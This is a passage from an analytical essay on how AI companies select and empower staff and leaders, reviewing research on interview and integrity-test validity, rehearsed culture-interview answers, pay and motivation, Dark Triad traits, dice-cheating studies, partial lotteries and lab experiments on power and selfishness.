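The adjustment is reasonable if the employer used the score to hire. Hiring the top-scoring half of applicants shrinks the spread of scores to 60% of what it was, which calls for raising the correlation by about two-thirds. But in many studies, researchers gave a new test to existing employees who had been hired some other way. Sackett and colleagues calculated that the proper adjustment in those cases is usually below 10%. Earlier researchers had applied the large adjustment to all studies. One influential analysis of structured interviews began with a raw correlation of .28, raised it to .37 because supervisors' ratings are unreliable, and then raised it to .51 for the narrow range of scores, a step Sackett and colleagues rejected.

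| Method | Older estimate | Estimate by Sackett and colleagues | Value exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge tests | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work samples | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Cognitive ability tests | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Integrity tests | .41 | .31 | .05 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaires | .31 | .19 | .02 |
| Unstructured interviews | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
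| Years of experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

Structured interviews, in which interviewers ask every candidate the same planned questions and score the answers on a common scale, ranked highest. The last column shows that the same method works much better in some workplaces than in others, so relying on the average is risky. Sackett's team asked readers to pay attention to this variation in a follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

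DeepMind's defined criteria are close to the structured model, and OpenAI's coding tests resemble work samples. Anthropic's culture interview is harder to classify. All candidates get one, but if one gets a scenario about a worthless stock and another gets one about a dip in revenue, their answers are not strictly comparable. The specific scenario may still help, since Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, highlight the finding that methods tailored to a job generally predict performance in it better.

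None of these coefficients measures how well a culture interview predicts the conduct it is meant to screen for. Supervisors rate the work they see and value, and they might give a lower rating to an engineer who delays a launch by insisting on another safety test. An interview could therefore predict ratings well and still favour people who would keep quiet. No AI company appears to have published a comparison of candidates' culture interviews with their later conduct.

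### Tests of integrity

Employers in retail and banking have tried to measure honesty directly with integrity tests, which are questionnaires about attitudes to theft, past rule-breaking, or traits such as dependability. The results in the older literature are impressive. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 validity coefficients and estimated a correlation of .41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of performance.

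Much of the evidence on integrity tests came from companies that sell them. In *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) kept only the 104 studies that met professional standards and estimated a correlation of .15 between test scores and job performance. Studies by the tests' publishers averaged .27 and those by other researchers .12. The publishers may have studied different tests or jobs, so the gap does not prove that they cheated. Van Iddekinge's team and its critics also disagreed about which studies to count. In its reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), the team reported that only about 30% of the older studies it could obtain met its criteria.

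Sackett and colleagues got the table's figure of .31 for integrity tests by averaging two conflicting results, which they re-estimated at .44 for the older and .18 for the newer. The average represents neither result, so a reader who finds one more convincing has reason to use its re-estimate instead.

For people with access to dangerous systems, misconduct matters more than performance, and the tests at first seem to predict it better. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found a coefficient of .32 for "counterproductive work behavior", which includes theft and absence. But it was .42 when employees reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used company records and .11 when other people reported it. People who admit to bad behaviour on one questionnaire may also admit to it on the next, which would inflate the .42, and employers may miss most misconduct, which would lower the other two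 figures. Both are probably true to some extent, so the real value may lie in between.

Which end is closer to the truth makes a considerable difference. Assuming bell curves again, a company that wanted to screen out half of the worst tenth of applicants would have to reject about 29% of all applicants if the coefficient were .32, and about 40% if it were .15. In the second case, about seven in eight of the people rejected would be from outside that worst tenth. A company with many applicants might accept that for a job with access to model weights, but it would be much less willing to apply the same cutoff to a researcher it had spent a year trying to recruit.

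### Questions that candidates can rehearse

An interview question is useful only if different kinds of people answer it differently. Suppose half of Anthropic's candidates would accept worthless stock for the sake of safety. If the question surprises them, 80% of these sincere candidates and 30% of the others give the answer the interviewer hopes for, so a good answer raises the chance that a candidate is sincere from 50% to 73%. Once everyone knows the question, perhaps 95% of the sincere candidates and 90% of the others give that answer, and it raises the chance to only 51%. These numbers are invented, but any question with an obvious right answer will tend to become less useful as more candidates learn of it.

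The stock question is now very well known. Candidates had discussed it on Blind before Axios and Fortune reported it, and coaching companies such as Exponent sell preparation for the culture interview. Some applicants pay more than $4,000 for private coaching, according to Fore. Anthropic encourages candidates to practise their answers with its model, and its *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) suggests asking the model what the company values in candidates. Anthropic forbids AI help during live interviews unless it says otherwise, but by then candidates have had plenty of time to learn the answer.

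Research suggests that many job applicants fake their answers. Julia Levashina and Michael Campion, in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), found that more than 90% of the undergraduate job candidates they surveyed faked to some degree. Behaviour closer to lying was less common, ranging from 28% to 75% depending on the type. Birkeland and colleagues (2006) compared job applicants' scores on personality questionnaires with those of people who had nothing at stake. The applicants scored almost half a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, the traits that employers most obviously want.

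Some psychologists don't worry much about candidates giving the answers an employer wants, since a candidate who can work out what those are may also be good at the job. That is a reasonable defence of an interview for a sales post, but a weak one when the interview is meant to find out whether someone will be honest even against their own interests.

The question may even put honest candidates at a disadvantage. One Blind user told the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer", the candidate wrote in a post that Mills quotes. We can't check the story or know whether the answer affected the decision. But almost nobody would be happy to lose a fortune, and an interviewer who marks candidates down for admitting it will hire more people who are willing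 to pretend.

Good interviewers can recover some of the lost information. Exponent warns candidates to expect several minutes of follow-up on a single question, and a rehearsed position is harder to sustain when someone keeps asking about details. An answer about a past moral quandary is also easier to check, because the company could ask a former colleague about it. But coaches adapt too. *Anthropic Culture Interview* (Pelaez, 2026) advises candidates to show some scepticism instead of echoing the company's views, so an interviewer can no longer take scepticism as a sign of independence.

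The stock question may also screen out some candidates before they answer it. Candidates learn from it that the company might one day sacrifice their wealth, and those who can't stand the idea may withdraw. This effect persists when the question is widely known, and probably gets stronger. Its strength depends on whether candidates believe Anthropic would ever make that sacrifice.

### Does high pay attract the wrong people?

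A credible theory supports Amodei's worry. If people accept low pay to do work they believe in, low pay screens for belief, and raising it attracts people who don't share that belief. In Anthropic's early years, joining meant giving up a safe, well-paid job for shares that might never be worth anything. By 2026, someone who cared only about money had excellent reasons to join, so accepting an offer was no longer much evidence of motive. Axios reported that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public.

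Two well-known field experiments support the theory less than one might expect. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (2013), by Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi, describes a 2011 drive by the Mexican government to hire community development agents for poor municipalities. Each recruitment site was randomly assigned to advertise a wage of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQ scores and better previous earnings. These applicants also scored at least as well on measures of motivation for public service, so the extra money had not driven away committed applicants or reduced their share of the pool. They were also more likely to accept a job offer.

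*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera, Edward Davenport and Scott Lee, 2020) studied recruitment for a new post of community health worker in Zambia. The advertisements stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others, but the work and pay were the same. The career advertisements attracted applicants who cared less about others on average, but this difference appeared only among the less able applicants. The strongest applicants were as public-spirited as the strongest in the other districts, and the selection panels mostly picked the strongest. The people recruited through career advertisements made 29% more household visits than those recruited through service advertisements, and child malnutrition in their areas was about 25% lower.

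The Zambian result is more persuasive because it rests on what people did after they were hired. The Mexican study measured motivation by questionnaire, and applicants for a public service job could easily have exaggerated theirs. But the Zambian experiment changed career prospects and left pay alone, and there is contrary evidence on pay. In *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019), Erika Deserranno found that advertising higher earnings for village health promoters in Uganda discouraged the most socially minded people from applying, apparently because a lucrative job looked less like a way of helping.

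These findings apply only partly to AI companies. They undermine the claim that better pay must attract worse people. They also suggest that an employer that selects well can attract ambitious applicants and still find public-spirited ones among them. But the higher Mexican wage was a third above the lower one, a far smaller gap than the one between a professor's salary and an offer of $100 million. An offer that large might attract a different sort of person than an extra 1,250 pesos a month does.

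A Zambian health worker who wanted a promotion could earn it by visiting more households, so ambition served the mission. An AI researcher with a large shareholding may instead have to choose between money and the mission, for instance when deciding whether to report a problem that would delay a profitable model. None of the three experiments put anyone in that position. Anthropic reduces the conflict a little by matching employees' donations of shares, up to a quarter of their equity grant. The match should appeal more to people who plan to give money away, but the company does not say how many employees use it.

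### Hiring people who agree

Suppose the culture interview works, and Anthropic hires only people who share its mission. Managers could then supervise less closely, and staff would be less likely to revolt if the company cancelled a product for safety reasons. Anthropic says that a common mission lets its staff act quickly together "rather than being pulled in multiple directions by competing goals".

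*Consequences of Individuals' Fit at Work* (2005), by Amy Kristof-Brown and colleagues, found that people who fit their organisation's values were more satisfied (a correlation of .44) and more committed to it (.51). The correlation with job performance was only .07. Fit makes people want to stay, which is valuable to a company whose rivals offer very high pay, but it hardly improves their work.

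Screening may also make staff more alike. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that organisations attract similar people, select those who fit and lose those who don't, until the staff share the same blind spots. Anthropic's employees interview applicants and so help choose their future colleagues, much as its trustees choose their successors. If most employees believe that a careful company should build powerful AI before a careless one does, an applicant who doubts this will probably have to persuade an interviewer who has based a career on it.

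Committed staff are not necessarily obedient. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company, and in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned out of fear that the company and its competitors were racing to build something nobody could control. People who believe in a mission may be the first to object when they think their leaders have abandoned it, but an interviewer can easily confuse them with people who believe in the leaders, who will be the last to object.

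In the question about stock, the company has already chosen safety, and the candidate only has to go along with management and accept the loss. The answer doesn't show whether the candidate would object in the more dangerous case, where management wants to release a model that the candidate thinks is unsafe. A candidate's account of a past disagreement with a boss would be better evidence of that, particularly if the boss confirmed it.

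## Who rises to power, in personality studies and experiments with lotteries

Interviewers can choose only among people who apply, and boards mostly promote people who want promotion, so selection effects can begin before any screening. Psychologists have looked for these effects with personality questionnaires, and economists have used experiments with dice.

### Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism

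Much of the personality research concerns three traits that psychologists have called the Dark Triad since 2002. People high in narcissism have a grand view of themselves and want admiration. People high in psychopathy are callous and impulsive and feel little guilt. People high in Machiavellianism manipulate others strategically and bend moral rules when it suits them. All three traits involve selfishness and reduced empathy, according to *Associations of HEXACO and dark traits with power and gender harassment*.

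Psychopathic traits exist to some degree throughout the normal population, and only extreme scores or combinations meet the clinical definition, according to *When it's not safe to be me*, a paper on managers and their staff. Some of the traits are attractive. In an article for SPSP, a society of psychologists, Karen Landay and Peter Harms describe psychopathy in business as a mixture of boldness, impulsiveness and indifference to others.

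Researchers usually measure narcissism by asking people about themselves. In the most common questionnaire, people read pairs of statements, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd", and pick the one that fits them better. In a commercial test for employers, people answer true or false to statements like "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again". Chief executives seldom fill in such forms for researchers, so some studies use substitutes, such as how prominent the executive's photograph is in the annual report.

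### Becoming a leader and leading well

In *Narcissism and Leadership*, Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015) combined the results of many studies and examined two outcomes separately. The first was whether others saw someone as a leader, often after a group discussion with nobody in charge. The second was how well people led once they had the job.

More narcissistic people were slightly more likely to become leaders. Across 18 samples with 3,131 people, the correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader was .16 after a correction for imprecise measurement. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of the more narcissistic half of a group would land in the top half for leadership, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

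A small advantage matters more when many people compete for few posts. Suppose a thousand candidates compete for 100 posts, as in the earlier example, and selectors follow only the group's impressions. With a correlation of .16, the most narcissistic tenth would win about 16 posts instead of 10. If there were only ten posts, they would win about two instead of one.

The correlation may differ in a contest for a company's top job, because 12 of the 18 samples consisted of undergraduates. The correlation was .18 when the raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known the person longer, though this difference could be due to chance. Grijalva and colleagues describe an earlier study of discussion groups that met for several weeks. Members found the narcissists confident and entertaining at first, but hostile and arrogant by the end. A board that relies on a few interviews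 may therefore be easier to charm than one that talks to a candidate's former colleagues.

Extraversion, the tendency to be outgoing and assertive, explained narcissists' whole advantage in becoming leaders. Narcissists tend to be extraverted, and groups tend to pick extraverts. Among equally extraverted people, narcissists were no more likely than others to become leaders. Selectors get some narcissism when they reward people for talking confidently, though they apparently don't want narcissism itself. They could avoid much of the problem by giving less weight to how a candidate comes across in person.

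Narcissism had almost no correlation with leading well (.03 across 32 samples). Using a leader's narcissism score to guess whether they were better than average would barely beat a coin toss. Narcissists did rate their own leadership more highly (a correlation of .29). In six samples of working adults, leaders with moderate narcissism scores did slightly better than those with very low or very high scores, but this pattern accounted for less than 1% of the differences in ratings.

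*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders, slightly less effective as leaders, and moderately less likely to lead by inspiring their staff. The link with becoming a leader appeared in men but was largely absent in women. *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* points out that the link appeared when researchers counted the leadership positions people had held, but not when they asked peers who led informally. Because the count covers past positions, the link could partly reflect how holding those positions changed people.

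Landay and colleagues concluded that worry about psychopathic leaders "may be overblown", which is fair if the worry is that psychopaths run most companies. But in the SPSP article, Landay and Harms also say that organisations fail to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies, and a few such men could do great damage in very powerful posts.

Researchers know much less about whether Machiavellians become leaders, although Machiavellianism is the trait closest to the popular idea of a schemer. A good schemer would also see which answers on a questionnaire look bad, which complicates any proposal to screen leaders for malevolent traits. There is better evidence on how well Machiavellians do their jobs. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples and found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy tended to perform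 worse at work.

The studies judged how well people led mainly by the opinions of their supervisors, colleagues or subordinates. Like ratings of new staff, these opinions can miss whatever a manager hides from the people giving them.

### Dishonest students and government jobs

Economists have tested honesty by giving people a chance to cheat instead of a questionnaire. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) asked 669 final-year students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the numbers, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but about 34% reported totals that fewer than 1% of honest people would reach. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job.

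Hanna and Wang tested whether cheating at dice for small sums is related to corruption by giving the same task to 165 government nurses. For a separate experiment, Hanna and another colleague recorded the nurses' attendance in random checks over two years. Nurses who reported above-average totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent, a modest link between the game and misconduct in a real job.

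In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) found the opposite pattern in Denmark, which often ranks as the world's least corrupt country. They asked 862 Copenhagen students of law, economics and political science to guess the outcome of 40 dice rolls. Students kept each guess in their heads, saw the roll and then reported what they had guessed. An honest student would average about 6.7 correct guesses. Barfort and colleagues used the number of correct guesses above that to estimate how often each student cheated. For example, 20 correct guesses implied cheating 40% of the time. Students who put public administration among their top two careers cheated 36% of the time on average, and the others 46%.

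The difference probably comes from what each job offers. Government jobs in India pay much the same whatever a person's ability, but they give dishonest people opportunities to collect bribes. Danish officials rarely take bribes and earn less than they could in business, so people who mainly want money go elsewhere. Barfort and colleagues found that differences in generosity and interest in pay explained about 30% of the gap in cheating.

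They also asked students to choose between public and private jobs at nine different pay gaps, and found that higher public pay would attract more dishonest candidates. This seems to conflict with the Mexican experiment in the previous section, in which a higher wage did not put off public-spirited applicants. But that experiment did not test honesty, and the Danish students were choosing between hypothetical salaries.

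Studies from other countries complicate this explanation. *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) found that law students in Ukraine who wanted to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were more willing to cheat and bribe in experimental games than those who wanted private practice, which fits the Indian result. But *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) found that students in Russia who wanted government jobs cheated and bribed less, despite widespread corruption there. Hanna and Wang mention a small Indonesian study that found no link.

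If honest Russians enter the civil service and it remains corrupt, they may change after joining, they may leave, or their less honest colleagues may win the promotions. All of these studies recorded the careers students wanted, not the ones they entered, so they can't show which explanation is right.

A job at an AI company could likewise attract different people depending on what they expect to gain from it. Nobody appears to have given a dice task to applicants for such jobs. Like the culture interview, the task would be much less useful for screening candidates once they knew its purpose.

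### Choosing leaders by lottery

A lottery stops ambition and charm from helping anyone win. If the 100 posts in the earlier example went to random candidates, would-be abusers would win about 10 of them instead of 18. Holding office would still corrupt a tenth of the 90 honest winners, so about 19 office-holders would abuse their power instead of 26. That is the same result as in the earlier example when a screen caught half of the would-be abusers. A drawback of lotteries is that many winners might be bad at the job.

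A partial lottery draws one person at random from a shortlist of the best candidates. The University of Basel adopted this method for professorships in 1718 because powerful families had been controlling appointments. A family could still get its candidate onto the shortlist of three, but it could not be sure he would win.

Berger, Osterloh and colleagues suggested in *How to prevent leadership hubris?* (2020) that a partial lottery might also change how leaders behave. Winning a contest may confirm overconfident people's belief that they are exceptional and deserve more than others. Leaders who know that luck helped them win should find this harder to believe.

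In an experiment in Zurich, 864 students were split into groups of six, and each took a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In some groups, the student with the best score became leader. In others, a lottery chose the leader from either the top three or all six. The leader then decided how to divide money, in units worth about 11 US cents. An equal split gave everyone 210 units, and the default gave the leader 220 and the others 190 each. Two selfish options gave the leader either 270 units, with 130 for each of the others, or 370, with 10 for each of the others. The most selfish option also reduced the group's total to 420 units, compared with 1,260 under an equal split.

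| How the group got its leader | Leader's average lead over followers, in correct answers | Overconfident leaders who chose selfishly | Other leaders who chose selfishly | All leaders who chose selfishly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | about 7 | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lottery among the top three | about 3.5 | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |
| Lottery among all six | about 2 | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |

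Overconfident leaders, who had overestimated their own quiz scores, behaved much better when chosen by a partial lottery than by a contest. Berger and colleagues also tested whether contest winners were taking a fair reward for their skill. When they described the contest to other students and told them how much better the leaders had scored, only 7% thought a selfish split was appropriate.

The partial lottery looks much less useful in the table's last two columns. Berger and colleagues do not list these totals, but their regression results imply them. Leaders who were not overconfident behaved worse after a partial lottery, which almost cancelled the improvement among the overconfident. An organisation that switched from a contest to a partial lottery would have had 13 selfish leaders instead of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Berger and colleagues reported the reversal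 but left it for later research because their theory concerned only overconfident people.

Another limitation is that the students estimated their scores after they learned whether they were leaders. Winning a contest could itself raise someone's estimate, so the overconfident leaders in the three groups may have been different kinds of people. Because no student had to seek the post, the experiment also could not show whether a lottery keeps power-hungry people from getting it.

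The partial lottery halved the leaders' advantage in skill, but it drew from half of each group. Drawing from the same number of top candidates loses less skill when the pool of candidates is larger. If skill follows a bell curve and selectors measure it perfectly, drawing from the top three of six candidates loses about 44% of the best candidate's advantage over the average one, compared with about 12% when drawing from the top three of a hundred.

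Choosing by lottery sacrifices even less performance when selectors measure skill imperfectly. Even with a method as good as a structured interview, the top scorer among a hundred candidates would outperform the second or third only about 56% of the time. A lottery among three well-qualified candidates for a board or a group of trustees would therefore sacrifice little, but it could sacrifice a great deal for a research post if one candidate knew how to do something that the other two did not.

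### Are AI founders a selected group?

Some founders of AI companies have raised billions of dollars to build a technology that they themselves call dangerous. One argument holds that people who do this must be unusually confident or ambitious. It has three premises:

- Many people with the necessary talent believe that AI is dangerous, but they differ in how much they trust themselves to handle it and how much they want to be in charge.
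- The more confident and ambitious among them are more likely to start a company, while the others join one, stay in universities or refuse to take part.
- Investors favour founders who sound sure of themselves.

The first premise is hard to doubt, and the second is plausible. Research on narcissism offers some indirect support for the third, since confident people make their best impression on people they have just met. But an investor who puts in billions may spend months studying a company, and no one knows how well findings about student discussion groups apply to such investors.

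The argument can hold even if founders are no more vain or hungry for power than other people. Suppose a hundred equally able scientists estimate the chance that a new AI company would cause a disaster. Their estimates average 20%, and only the few who put the chance below 5% start companies. If the average is right, every founder has underestimated the danger. The founders could be right instead, but their decision to start companies doesn't show that they are.

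Concern about rivals could also lead a scientist to start a company. Suppose she thinks that existing companies have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that a careful new competitor would reduce that chance to 18%. She can call the technology dangerous, doubt her own abilities and still reasonably start a company. On this view, founders differ from other scientists mainly in what they expect others to do.

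This reply weakens the inference from founding a company to wanting power, but it also relies on the founder's judgement of herself. She has to believe that her company will be more careful than its rivals, that it will stay that way under pressure from investors, and that its entry won't make the others hurry. If its entry raised the danger to 22%, then by the same reasoning she should stay out. Overconfident people are more likely to get these judgements wrong in their own favour, so a founder can easily be both concerned about rivals and overconfident.

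No published study appears to have compared the founders of leading AI companies with similar scientists who had the chance to start one and declined. Such a study would be difficult because there are few founders, and they would know which answers made them look good. Measuring founders from public information instead is no solution, because most people who study AI founders already have an opinion of them. Grijalva and colleagues warn that researchers who invent their own measures from such information can unintentionally bias the measures towards the result they expect.

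It is also hard to infer motives from conduct. A founder who worries mainly about rivals should welcome strict rules for every company, including her own, but so might an ambitious founder whose smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Some people refuse to give up control because they love power, and others because they sincerely believe that their successors would be less careful.

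## Laboratory experiments on power, judgement and honesty

Experiments that assign power at random can show how power changes people, provided the experimenter finds a way to make a student powerful in a laboratory. A personality questionnaire can suggest who will gain power, but not how having it will change them.

### How to make someone powerful for an hour

In the most common method, some participants spend a few minutes writing about a time when they had power over somebody. Others write about a time when somebody had power over them, or about an ordinary conversation from the day before. This is cheap and works online, but it doesn't give participants any actual power. It is also prone to demand effects, in which participants do what they think the experimenter expects.

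Other experimenters assign roles. In *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers in a simulated task. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer workers, and the rest could only persuade. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that supervisors with formal powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They also rated their workers lower than the other supervisors did, and fewer of them wanted to meet their worker for a coffee (35%, compared with 79%).

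Four decades later, MacLellan repeated the experiment on a small scale for a bachelor's thesis, and supervisors with formal powers used them in only one of 16 attempts. The thesis is only weak evidence against Kipnis's result, but Kipnis's study was also small, with 28 students.

People given a role in an experiment may also act the way they think the role requires. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and for decades many textbooks presented this as proof that power leads people to mistreat others. Thibault Le Texier's *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards.

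The strongest test gives people real control over other people's pay, so they don't have to imagine having power. An experimenter picks leaders at random, gives some of them more followers or more choices than others, and pays everyone according to what the leaders decide. Leaders would have to give up money to look good to the experimenter, so demand effects matter less.

For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues described the experiment's game to 90 students other than the participants, and these students rated leaders with more followers and more choices as more powerful. The researchers did not ask the leaders themselves how powerful they felt, because the question would have revealed the purpose of the experiment.

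### The approach-inhibition theory

Much of this research tests a theory that Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). They argue that power brings rewards and freedom, so powerful people go after what they want (approach). A lack of power brings threats, punishment and constraint, so people without power hold back (inhibition). The theory predicts that powerful people will feel better, notice rewards more, think more automatically and act with less restraint.

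Acting with less restraint can be good or bad. An engineer who feels powerful might be quicker to warn colleagues about a dangerous model, and also quicker to bully them. The theory therefore doesn't predict that power makes people dishonest unless something else, such as temptation, inclines them to be.

The largest test so far is *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis led by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University. It combined 1,712 effect sizes from 813 samples with 269,534 participants, and the results supported the theory. Power was more strongly linked to approach than to inhibition, and it seemed to affect behaviour mainly through emotion.

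*Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), a separate meta-analysis, combined 245 samples, many of them Chinese. It found that power had a correlation of .20 with approach behaviour and −.14 with inhibition. For the worse kinds of approach behaviour, such as dishonesty, aggression and self-serving conduct, the correlation was .19. If power and bad conduct both follow a bell curve, about 56% of the more powerful half of people would be in the worse-behaved half, compared with 50% if there were no link.

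Even that modest figure doesn't show how much bad conduct power causes, because Wei and Jiao pooled experiments with surveys, and surveys can't rule out that pushy people are more likely to gain power. They also separated actual power, such as a person's rank, from the feeling of power. The feeling accounted for 89% of what the two together could explain about approach behaviour, and actual power for 11%. But a questionnaire about feeling powerful partly measures confidence, and confident people may behave boldly at any rank. The evidence is thinner for actual power, which is what a board gives someone it appoints as chief executive.

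The two meta-analyses also differ on whether powerful people are more likely to help others. Sabey says they are. Wei and Jiao, who counted helping as a form of inhibition, found that powerful people helped slightly less, though the correlation (−.07) could be due to chance.

In a well-known experiment on judgement, people drew the letter E on their own foreheads. Those who had just recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants were thinking less about other people's point of view. Bendahan and colleagues cite other experiments in which powerful people ignored advice or became overconfident.

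But MacLellan describes an experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park (2001) with a contrasting result. Participants played either professors or students and exchanged emails about a meeting. The "professors" remembered more of the details, perhaps because they felt responsible for the outcome. Power may therefore make people more attentive when they see it as a duty and less attentive when they see it as a freedom. This could affect how carefully an executive reads a warning about a new model before deciding what to do.

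### Leaders who set their followers' pay

Bendahan and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland for their first experiment and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had either one or three followers, and either three or four options for dividing points worth real money. The followers sat in the same room but had no say and did not know who their leader was.

| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
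|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Equal | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Selfish | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very selfish (only for leaders with four choices) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Both selfish choices reduced the group's total, because followers lost six points for every five the leader gained. The very selfish choice earned a leader about $8 more than the default in a 15-minute experiment.

Leaders with one follower and three choices took a selfish option 39% of the time. Having three followers alone raised this to 61%, and having a fourth choice alone raised it to 59%. Leaders with three followers and four choices took a selfish option 78% of the time.

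Giurge and colleagues used the same payoffs, in euros, and analysed the decisions of 149 student leaders at a European university. Their results agree on only half of this:

| Followers | Choices | Selfish leaders, Bendahan and colleagues | Selfish leaders, Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Three | 39% | 24% |
| Three | Three | 61% | 26% |
| One | Four | 59% | 53% |
| Three | Four | 78% | 47% |

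Giving leaders a fourth choice made them more selfish in both experiments, although the result in the second depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Giving them more followers made a difference only in the first experiment.

Another problem with using the number of followers to measure power is that it also changed how much each follower lost. A leader who took the selfish option gained 50 points either way, but a single follower lost 60 points, while three followers lost 20 each. Leaders with three followers may therefore have felt that they were doing less harm to anyone in particular. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing from taxpayers, each of whom loses very little. An AI executive who accepts a tiny added risk to each of a billion users is in a similar position.

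The fourth choice has a similar problem, because it tripled what a leader could gain by being selfish. Someone who would not take money from a classmate for $3 might do it for $8 without having changed. The very selfish option may also have made the selfish one look moderate.

### Honest leaders over fifteen rounds

The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues is more revealing because it followed the same leaders over time. Several weeks before the game, students filled in a questionnaire that measured honesty. Just before playing, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% chose the equal split and 3% chose the selfish option. Everyone saw these results, so each leader knew what the group considered right.

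The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three choices. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers. In the third, the same 72 got a very selfish option that raised their own pay from 100 points to 250 and cut each follower's from 70 to 10. The other 96 carried on as before. Leaders earned $59 on average, and the highest earner made $98.

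| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power: chance of five selfish decisions out of five | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Other leaders: chance of five selfish decisions out of five | 14% | 13% | 15% |

Most of the rise came in the third stage, with the new option. The smaller rise in the second stage, when leaders got more followers, could have been due to chance. Together with Giurge and colleagues' results, this suggests that wide discretion is more dangerous than having many subordinates. Discretion is also easier for a company to limit, for instance by requiring a second signature.

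Many leaders who had said that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option later chose it themselves. In the last two stages, 81% of those who gained power chose it at least once, as did 53% of those who gained no power.

Bendahan and colleagues found that students who had scored high on honesty made fewer selfish decisions at the start. But when leaders gained power, selfish decisions increased about as much among honest leaders as among less honest ones, as far as the researchers could tell. They concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from the corrupting effect of power.

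That conclusion is fair but easy to overstate. If power worsens everyone's behaviour equally, people who start out more honest still end up behaving better than others, so selecting for honesty remains worthwhile. The experiment could also have missed a modest protective effect of honesty, because only 72 leaders gained power.

The researchers found that power had a larger effect on leaders with high testosterone. They measured testosterone but did not alter it, so something associated with it could be responsible. A single correlational result from students does not justify screening anyone.

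### Moral reasoning

Giurge and colleagues tested whether power also changes how people think about right and wrong. After leaders learned how many followers and choices they would have, but before they divided the money, they considered three moral dilemmas. One was about a doctor deciding whether to give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. Leaders ranked the considerations that mattered most to them, and the researchers calculated what share were matters of principle, such as justice or the good of everyone, rather than self-interest or other people's approval.

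The average share was 39%, and having three followers instead of one lowered it by nearly 7 percentage points. A larger prize can explain why someone takes more money in the game, but it can't easily explain why they reason differently about a doctor in an unrelated dilemma.

The evidence that the change in reasoning led to worse conduct is weaker. Leaders with three followers reasoned in a less principled way but were no more selfish, while leaders with four choices were more selfish but reasoned as before. Giurge and colleagues found some signs that followers indirectly made leaders more selfish by changing how leaders reasoned, but only in an exploratory analysis, and the effect disappeared when they controlled for age, education and similar factors.

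### Does power corrupt people or amplify them?

Many psychologists now say that power amplifies traits people already have, whereas Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt suggests that it makes people worse whatever they were like before. Sabey, who compares power to caffeine, advises companies to choose the right people before they hand out power, or to train them.

The two claims have different implications for screening. Suppose one candidate acts selfishly in 10% of minor decisions and another in 30%. If power corrupts everyone equally, these figures might rise to 40% and 60%. Choosing the better candidate then helps as much as before, but even that candidate acts selfishly 40% of the time, so the company needs strong safeguards whomever it picks. If power amplifies existing tendencies, the figures might become 5% and 60%. Choosing well then matters far more, and the better candidate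 needs much less oversight.

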